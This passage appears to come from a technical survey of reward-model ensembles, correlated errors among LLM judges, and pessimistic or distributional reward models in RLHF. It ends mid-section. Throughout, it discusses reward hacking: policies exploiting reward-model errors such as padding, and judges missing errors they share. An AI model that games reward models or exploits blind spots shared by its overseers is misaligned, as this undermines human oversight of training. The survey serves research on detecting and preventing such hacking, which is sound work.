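A perfect judge would have found a correct answer to 44 of the problems. The three rules at the bottom beat the plain mean by one problem, which could easily be chance.

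On average, an ensemble of five reward models chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. There was much stronger evidence that the ensemble reduced the overrating of the chosen answers. An ensemble can therefore make the scores more accurate without improving the choices much.

These results come from one task and five fairly small reward models, three of them from the same family. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so few problems could reveal a difference between the rules. A stronger model might make mistakes that are more convincing, or produce more correct answers for the reward models to find.

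### How much error real judges share

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Some of this agreement may come from unusually tempting options, but it was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

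Shared errors also matter when the judge resembles the system it grades, because the judge then accepts mistakes it would also make. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that nine judges all favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A policy and a reward model built from the same pretrained model may therefore share errors before any optimization begins.

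Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the overlap expected by chance. If this trend continues, judges will make fewer mistakes, but a second judge will catch a smaller proportion of them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair had been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of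 the time, compared with about 94% for simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. That doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On a different task, where each pair had a known better answer, it was worth 2.0. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people from the human labels, and these were worth 4.0 to 5.8.

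The newest measurements show even more overlap among the most capable judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.20 and were equivalent to 2.8. A majority vote was right 93% of the time with the three large models and 71% with the five small ones, so a developer has to consider the judges' accuracy as well as their effective number.

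### What an average correlation misses

Correlations between pairs of judges' errors don't determine how often all the judges are wrong together. Suppose two groups each have three judges, and each judge is wrong on half of all questions. In the first group, either no judges or exactly two are wrong on any question, and the four possible patterns are equally common. In the second, either one judge is wrong or all three are, again with four equally common patterns. The correlation between any two judges' errors is zero in both groups, but all three judges are wrong on a quarter of questions in the second group and never in the first.

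Chen (2026) proves this point in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measures the gap with 67 models. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small sample. Still, a developer who relies on the average correlation may underestimate the risk that all models fail together.

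The measured correlation between judges can fall as a panel becomes less accurate. Hossain and colleagues simulated mistakes concentrated among judges whose votes were easily changed by the order of the two answers. As these mistakes increased, the majority was wrong more often, but the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of effective judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

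### Which differences between judges help

Changing the prompt or the random seed does little to raise a panel's effective number. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left it between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Hossain and colleagues found that adding a second judge that differed only in its training seed raised a panel's effective number by just 0.11.

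*SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, found a large advantage from mixing model families, but other researchers found a small one or none. *SynthAVE* estimates that its 21 judges, made from different models and prompts, are equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. The table shows the correlation between two models' errors.

| Models | Same family or company | Different ones |
|---|---|---|
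| *SynthAVE*, 21 judges | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, 15 models on varied questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, 15 models on harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Chen's models answered questions instead of judging answers, so those rows are only indirect evidence about judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that mixing model families doesn't make errors independent when all the judges get the same prompt. According to Goel and colleagues, using a different architecture may not be enough to make errors independent either.

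Differences in pretraining did help Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, although some hacks survived because every model in the ensemble rewarded them. Another option is to mix strong judges with weak ones, which make more mistakes but different ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 71% of the time, more often than any other panel they tested. On another, it was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the panel of three large models from different companies.

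### Checks from outside the ensemble

Checks are most reliable for maths problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests, because they don't depend on a judge's taste. Chen shows that one set of graded questions is also enough to calculate in advance how accurate a panel could be. If all the models fail on the same 5.2% of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 94.8%.

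Open-ended answers have no such key, so developers often use another reward model as the check. Afrin and Shihab show that this can mislead them. To estimate each judge's error, the developer subtracts the check's score from the judge's score. Any random mistake in the check then appears in every estimate and looks like an error that all the judges share. In one audit, four reward models seemed equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, but part of that overlap may have come from the reward model used as the check.

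Two checks can solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The developer estimates the judges' errors once with each check and keeps only the variation that the two sets of estimates share. But such checks are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The answers that one model scored higher on open-ended prompts tended to get lower scores from the other, so at least one model was a poor guide to quality there.

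A small set of examples with trusted human labels is often the practical choice. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 such examples to choose between voting rules, and ended up with plain majority voting on each of eight datasets about factual accuracy. Guaranteeing a limit on reward hacking takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab calculated a limit from 80 pairs of answers, but it was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

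Human labels can also contain the error that the developer is looking for. If the annotators who supplied the training comparisons slightly favour long answers, similar annotators will favour them too when they supply new labels. Asking the new annotators to check for specific faults, such as padding or false claims, makes their labels more independent of the old ones. They should check some answers that every judge scores highly, since disagreement between judges will never flag those answers.

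## Pessimistic optimization: scoring an answer below its average

Optimization favours answers the reward model overrates, so an optimized policy's answers tend to score higher than they should. Pessimistic optimization compensates by lowering an answer's score when that score is uncertain. The worst-case and variance-penalty rules both do this, but neither has a justification for the size of its discount, and both need an ensemble. Other researchers have derived the discount from a general principle, or found ways to apply one with a single reward model.

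### One formula behind three rules

Hahami and colleagues begin with the possible scores of an answer and a probability p for each. With ten judges, each judge's score has a probability of 1/10. They then imagine an adversary who wants the answer to look bad and can replace p with another distribution, Q. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p, and so tries to minimize

average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)

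The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach. It takes three steps to find.

1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one score to another can't reduce the total. This requires r + β log(Q(r)/p(r)) to have the same value for every possible score r.
2. Solving for Q gives Q(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(−r/β) under p. Low scores gain probability and high scores lose it.
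3. For this Q, the adversary's payment comes to −(average of r under Q) − β log Z. Adding the average of r under Q cancels the first term and leaves only the second.

The result is

pessimistic reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

Answer A from the running example has eight scores of +2 and two of −2. At β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of −2 from 20% to 93%. This lowers the average score to −1.73, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 gives A a pessimistic reward of about −0.46. The compromise answer C has ten scores of 0, so its average stays at 0 under any reweighting, and C now scores higher than A. A scores higher than C only if β is above about 1.44.

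| β | Pessimistic reward for A | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.05 | −1.92 | −24.40 |

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the probabilities much, and the reward approaches the mean, 1.2. The penalty is negligible when β is very small, so the adversary puts nearly all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the formula gives exactly m − s²/(2β), which is the variance-penalty rule with a weight λ of 1/(2β) on the variance.

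A's scores are far from normally distributed, so at β = 0.25 the variance penalty gives A −3.92 (last column), although no judge scored it below −2. No weighted average of the judges' scores could be that low.

The variance also does not reflect the direction of the disagreement. Suppose another answer gets 0.4 from eight judges and 4.4 from two. It has the same mean and variance as A, so the variance penalty at β = 1 gives both answers −0.08. The full formula gives the new answer 0.62 and A −0.46, because two judges who see an unusual merit are less worrying than two who see a serious fault.

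### What the formula leaves open

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, so the developer doesn't have to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal. Setting them equal can make λ large. The ensembles of Coste and colleagues worked well with a KL penalty of β = 0.01, for which the formula would set λ to 50. A developer who finds this too harsh can multiply the adversary's β by a constant, but must then tune that constant instead.

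Small ensembles also give poor estimates. With five members, the typical error in the variance is about 71% of its true value. With so few scores, the full formula tends to give too small a discount, and at small β a single low score can determine the result. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. Unlike the full formula, however, the variance penalty can produce a reward below every judge's score. A developer who uses it could prevent this by using the lowest score in the ensemble as a floor.

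The same paper derives an optimistic formula as well. Under the usual KL penalty, the best policy multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, one can average this multiplier over the possible scores, which amounts to giving the answer a reward of

β log(average of exp(r/β))

This is never below the mean. At β = 1 it gives A a reward of 1.78, so disagreement between the judges now helps A. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a discount. Pessimism has to be justified by the fact that optimization tends to select overrated answers, and by the view that giving a bad answer is worse than missing a good one. The paper is purely theoretical, so nobody yet knows whether its exact formula trains better policies than the simpler rules.

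### Guarantees and the data they need

Other research shows that pessimism can be necessary when a system learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Ordinary training finds the weights that best fit the comparisons. Their pessimistic method keeps every set of weights that fits almost as well. It scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these sets assigns it, then chooses the policy with the highest score, much as Γ-maximin does with a set of probabilities.

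Pessimism helps with answers that people have rarely compared. An answer that won its only comparison by luck may have the highest estimated reward, but many other weights fit the data nearly as well, so its lowest plausible reward is low. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible answers in which the best-fitting reward leads to a policy that is, on average, at least 0.1 worse than the best one, however many comparisons the developer collects. With the pessimistic method, the upper bound on this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves the bound.

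The guarantee's coverage condition requires the comparisons to contain enough information about the answers a good policy would give. They don't have to cover bad answers, because the discount keeps the policy away from answers the data leave uncertain. If the data don't cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds relative to any policy they do cover.

Comparisons reveal only differences between answers, so coverage has to be relative too. If all answers to a prompt share some feature, comparing them can't reveal its weight, but that weight can't affect their ranking either. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty relative to a reference answer. Otherwise, the method might apply a large discount for uncertainty that has no effect on the ranking.

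Their calculation isn't practical for a neural network. They suggest that the usual KL penalty can serve as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near the answers that the data cover. But a KL penalty doesn't always provide the same guarantee, whatever the value of β, according to Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO assumed that the developer knew how likely each training answer was to come from its source, or had a model close to that source. Developers often have neither. For example, the UltraFeedback dataset includes answers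 from GPT-4, whose probabilities OpenAI doesn't share.

The new method splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains a policy on each. It gives each answer the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns it, apart from a correction for each prompt, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 20% and 70%. The lowest values are 10%, 20% and 10%, which rescale to 25%, 50% and 25%, so the second answer becomes the most likely even though neither policy favoured it.

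The combined policy draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the other members. In this example it needs 2.5 draws on average, and more when the members agree less. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but their proof covers only a finite list of prompts and answers.

### Limiting rare answers in best-of-n

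In best-of-n, the danger comes from answers that the policy rarely gives. Huang and colleagues assume that the reward model is accurate on average for the policy's ordinary answers, with a mean squared error of ε², but it can still be very wrong about rare ones. Suppose the policy gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model scores it at 1 when it should score 0. This mistake adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error. The bad answer appears about 1% of the time with 10 draws but 63% of the time with 1,000, and when it appears, best-of-n usually picks it.

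Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can grow in proportion to ε√n. Drawing more answers also makes a good one more likely to appear, so some intermediate n is best. That n varies between prompts, and developers seldom know it in advance. Even with the best n, best-of-n can fall short of a good policy by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large.

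Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, samples from the policy

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β)

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. In the example, let the ordinary answers score 0 and set β = 0.1. The exponential multiplier from the usual KL penalty raises the bad answer's probability from 0.1% to 96%, whereas the new rule raises it to only 1.1%. The rule results from replacing the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which charges far more for making a rare answer common.

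To apply it, the developer draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate c. The program then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. A larger n makes the sampling more accurate without making the selection greedier. Beyond a certain n, drawing more answers can't lower the expected quality below a guaranteed level.

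Coverage sets a limit here too. If a good policy would always give an answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, the coverage number C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are problems on which the shortfall is at least ¼ × ε√C. With ε = 0.02 and C = 100, the shortfall on those problems is at least 0.05. Their own method matches this limit up to a constant factor when β is close to ε/√C.

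In the experiments, the Phi-3-Mini language model answered maths and science questions, with four reward models to choose from. The table shows the change in accuracy from the starting model on two of the tests, with 8,192 draws.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
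| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Many of these differences are within the margin of error. The clearest benefit came with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where pessimism prevented the harm but produced almost no gain, since a discount can't supply knowledge the reward model lacks. The comparison also favours pessimism somewhat, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A smaller n might have avoided much of the loss.

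### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Adam Block, who co-wrote that study, later helped develop a method meant to be less conservative. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that a limit on rare answers restricts them all equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their method, "caution", reverses curiosity, a technique that gives a learning system extra reward for exploring situations it can't predict.

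A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using only typical answers from the policy. Its predictions are accurate for similar answers and poor for unfamiliar ones. The score used in best-of-n is

r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error)²

Training the predictor requires prompts but no human judgments. Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts, then also used it on two harder tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when choosing from 512 answers.

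| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The gain of almost 10 points on GSM8K overstates the advantage over well-tuned best-of-n, which reached 79.3% at a smaller n. On the two harder tests, the penalty worked best when used without the reward. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's biases dominate its scores on problems this hard. Much of the benefit there came from choosing typical answers, which works well only if the policy's typical answers are good.

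Some of the improvement may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think the missing line probably made the answer unfamiliar.

The predictor's design affects the results. Accuracy at the best setting fell from 81.0% to 74.9% when the target was a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's representation. Larger predictors made smaller errors but led to worse answers, because they could also predict the features of unusual ones. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting, where the reward model is accurate in the directions that matter and wrong only in unfamiliar ones.

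*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar penalty during reinforcement learning. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a representation that keeps mainly what helps predict human preferences. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the starting model's answers in this representation, so the method penalizes that distance.

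With Llama 2 as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the full method beat an ensemble with the worst-case rule on 45.5% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 16.7%. Most of this lead came from the reward model, since InfoRM without the penalty won on 44.0% and lost on 17.7%. The penalty looked better than the usual KL penalty, since the full method beat InfoRM with a KL penalty on 57% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13%. On harmlessness prompts the margin was much smaller, at 30% to 24%.

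### Lowering scores that the data do not support

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the discount into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and trains it further. At each step, a policy draws 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model selects its favourite. Training then changes the reward model to minimize

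(average score of the selected answers − average score of a reference model's answers) + w × (error in predicting the human comparisons)

where w sets the importance of fitting the comparisons. If the comparisons support a high score, lowering it makes the predictions worse, so the score stays high. A score that rests only on the reward model's guesses about unfamiliar answers has no such support, and training lowers it.

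Training a policy and a reward model against each other is often unstable. Xu and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by using best-of-n, which doesn't require retraining the policy when the reward model changes. They prove that the resulting policy performs about as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, assuming the reward model can represent the true reward.

They tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter models. A larger language model compared each policy's summaries with ones written by people. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the policy's summary after reinforcement learning, with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point in brackets.

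| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, PET turned a very poor policy into one of the best. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well, at 40.2%, so on this task PET mostly replaced an existing safeguard. The gain was clearer in best-of-64, where PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%, and on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone. PET scored 98.3% on the film reviews, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The model that judged those results had also labelled the training data, so the task had a single true reward by design.

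With a divergence of 114, this policy moved more than ten times as far from the starting model as the one with the KL penalty, and it performed at least as well. Distance alone is therefore a crude measure of the risk of reward hacking, although developers usually treat a large distance as a warning.

### What pessimism costs

A discount for uncertainty also lowers the scores of answers that are unusual but good. In the best-of-n example, the rule that raised a bad answer's probability to only 1.1% would also raise an excellent answer's probability to only 1.1%, even if that answer fully deserved its score. Combining safeguards can also produce too much caution, as when adding a KL penalty to PET lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. The coverage guarantees have the same limit, because they guarantee a match only with the policies that the data cover. If no annotator has seen a certain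 kind of answer, it is still discounted, however good it is.

The solution is to have people judge some of these answers. Zhu and colleagues note that a developer can also use the uncertainty behind the discount to choose which comparisons to collect, namely those between answers whose difference the data cover worst. The developer can thus be optimistic when choosing what to show annotators and pessimistic when training the policy. But this requires a good measure of uncertainty, which Gleave and Irving's ensembles did not provide.

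The discount also needs a well-calibrated measure of uncertainty. If an ensemble's scores are spread half as widely as they should be, the variance penalty is a quarter of its proper size. Hahami and colleagues attribute poor calibration partly to training labels that omit the annotator's confidence, and they recommend keeping that information.

Every method has at least one setting that determines how cautious it is, and the best value depends on things developers don't know. For inference-time pessimism, the ideal β depends on the reward model's true error and on the coverage number. For caution, giving the penalty 80% of the weight worked best on GSM8K, but on BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward altogether worked better. To find the right setting, developers need trusted judgments of quality for each kind of task.

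Pessimism offers no protection when a reward model is confidently wrong. If all ten judges give a faulty answer +2, the formula of Hahami and colleagues returns +2 at every β. Methods that use a single reward model rely on other signs of error, but each method misses some errors.

| Method | What lowers a score | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with a pessimistic rule | Disagreement between members | Those that all members share |
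| Inference-time pessimism | Rarity in the starting model's answers | Those in common answers |
| Caution | Features unlike those of typical answers | Those in typical answers |
| PET | Lack of support in the human comparisons | Those that the comparisons contain |

Padding could escape all four if annotators slightly prefer longer answers and padded ones are already common in the starting model.

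## Reward models that output a distribution

A distributional reward model needs only one network to show that an answer's score is uncertain, whereas an ensemble needs several. The network gives each answer a probability distribution over scores, such as an 80% chance of +2 and a 20% chance of −2. This distribution should stay wide for an answer that divides people, however much data the model learns from, while the members of an ensemble should agree more as they learn from more data.

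Most preference datasets have only one or a few labels for each pair of answers, and many don't record who gave them. A distribution fitted to such data may therefore not match the real spread of people's views.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) starts from hidden context, its term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input, including the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied and their momentary mistakes. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to give that information a low score, even though it would help a few students a great deal and barely inconvenience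 the rest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In the example below, from their proof, an answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other two.

| Answer | Value to each person | Average value | Win rates | Borda count |
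|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% against b, 60% against c | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% against a, 90% against c | 65% |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against a, 10% against b | 25% |

Answer a has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the reward model ranks answer b first because b beats c so often. A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so the 60% of people who gain a lot from answer a have no more influence than people with a slight preference.

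The Borda count and the average value give the same ranking if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer. The rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others. The Borda count isn't always the worse rule, since it gives less weight to extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But it lets people gain by lying about their preferences. In this example, a would come first if slightly more than a tenth of people, all supporters of a, falsely claimed to prefer c to b.

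The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. If a and b are equally common, a comes first once c's share of the answers falls from a third to below a quarter. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this could matter, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the frequencies could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

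### Learning a spread from single choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two reward models that output distributions. The mean-and-variance version gives each answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. It treats an annotator's values for two answers as independent draws, so that

P(annotator prefers a to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ turns any number into a probability, much as the sigmoid does. The categorical version divides the probability among ten fixed scores, so it can represent two groups with opposite views. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible in both versions.

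A single choice between two answers doesn't show how much annotators disagree, so the model has to infer the spread from win rates. Suppose an answer with a mean score of 0 is compared with a weaker answer at −1 and a stronger one at +1, and annotators agree on the scores of those two. If the first answer's standard deviation is 0.5, annotators prefer it to the weaker answer 98% of the time and to the stronger one 2% of the time. If its standard deviation is 3, the figures are 63% and 37%. An answer that does almost as well against good answers as against bad ones therefore gets a wide distribution. But it would have the same win rates if annotators couldn't judge it and chose at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues count such noise as hidden context too, so their spread doesn't distinguish random choices from differences in taste.

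They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts usually showed which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then fine-tuned reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to make chatbots give harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

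| Reward model | Criteria in the training data | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
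| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 1st percentile is the score that 99% of the distribution lies above. Harmful answers to these prompts were often helpful, so they had high means but wide distributions, which gave them low 1st-percentile scores. The entire improvement came from scoring answers by this more cautious measure, since both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when scored by their means.

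The models' outputs also showed that the data mixed two criteria. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between the answers' means accounted for 89% of the variation in value with helpfulness data, 77% with harmlessness data and only 53% with both.

This is good evidence that a reward model can detect a strong conflict in its data without information about the cause. However, the researchers created much of the conflict by relabelling, and a developer who knows about two criteria can train a separate reward model for each. They also didn't train a policy on these scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule would withstand optimization.

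### Predicting the quantiles of ratings

Ratings of single answers show spread more directly than comparisons do, because they have a scale. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses them to predict quantiles, the scores below which a given share of ratings falls. For the 10% quantile, training applies a penalty of 0.9 for each point by which the prediction exceeds a rating and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. The total penalty is lowest when a tenth of the ratings lie below the prediction.

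Dorka's model predicts a distribution of ratings for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, using fixed features from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. A small network then weights the attributes according to the prompt. If each answer has only one rating, the predicted spread is the variation among ratings of answers with similar features. That variation may come partly from human disagreement and partly from differences in quality that the features miss.

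The last step also hides conflict between attributes, because the model combines them by averaging their quantiles. Suppose an answer is certain to get 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the two have equal weight. Every quantile of the combined distribution is then 2, so the distribution has no spread. This step does preserve disagreement about a single attribute.

On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, Dorka's model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts single scores. The test uses only one number per answer, so it doesn't measure whether the distributions are accurate.

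To train a policy, Dorka replaces each possible score r with −exp(−λr), which penalizes low scores heavily, and averages over the distribution. This ranks answers in the same order as Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic formula when β = 1/λ. The resulting policy gave fewer extremely bad answers than one trained on ordinary scores.

### Separating taste from uncertainty

In *PRISM*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) aim to distinguish legitimate disagreement from the reward model's own uncertainty. Their reward model contains eight "experts", each of which gives an answer a mean score and a standard deviation. A router weights the experts according to the prompt, producing a mixture of normal distributions that can have several peaks. Differences between the experts' means are supposed to represent differences in taste, and the standard deviations to represent uncertainty.

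The experts learn from comparisons. For each expert, the probability of preferring y1 to y2 is approximately

σ((μ1 − μ2)/√(1 + (π/8)(s1² + s2²)))

Large standard deviations push the predicted preference probability toward 50% and make the expert's mean scores change less in response to that comparison. Zhou and colleagues then freeze the experts and train the router, partly on comparisons that state which criterion applies.

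The results partly fit the intended interpretation. Some experts were best at judging humour and storytelling, others at judging rigour and factual accuracy. The standard deviations were 25% higher on unfamiliar test data than on familiar data.

But training on comparisons doesn't require the model to separate the two kinds of spread. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer y1. An expert can fit this with a lead of about 1.4 and almost no variance, or with a lead of 3 and a total variance of about 9.4. Zhou and colleagues prove that training raises an expert's standard deviation when its prediction contradicts a label. People with lasting differences in taste give contradictory labels, so the model can also represent their disagreement as "uncertainty". Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their distributions with repeated human ratings.

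The new model's most striking accuracy result was on RPR, a synthetic dataset, where it was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for an ordinary reward model. This comparison also needs care, because each pair in RPR comes with two contexts that call for opposite preferences, and the ordinary model was trained without them. An earlier mixture model that did use context reached 82.2%.

Zhou and colleagues also trained three policies on about 10,000 prompts. The win rate against reference answers peaked early and then collapsed with the ordinary reward model, but stayed stable with the full mixture. The table shows the policies' scores on Arena-Hard, a separate test of chatbots.

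| Reward | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1.2 | 2.55 | 12.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 2.3 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Experts' means, weighted by the router | 3.05 | 6.15 | 19.2 |
| Full distribution, equal weights | 2.75 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| Full distribution, weighted by the router | 3.75 | 6.55 | 20.2 |

Using the full distribution instead of the weighted means added 0.4 to 1.0 points. Using the router instead of equal weights added 1.0 to 1.55, so choosing experts to suit the prompt seems to have mattered more than using the spread. The gain from the full distribution may also have another cause, because only that reward compares each answer with a reference answer. The formula in the paper's appendix squares the difference between the answer and the reference, so as printed it would reward an answer for being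 much worse than the reference. Training presumably used a version that keeps the sign of the difference.

### Peaks that follow human disagreement

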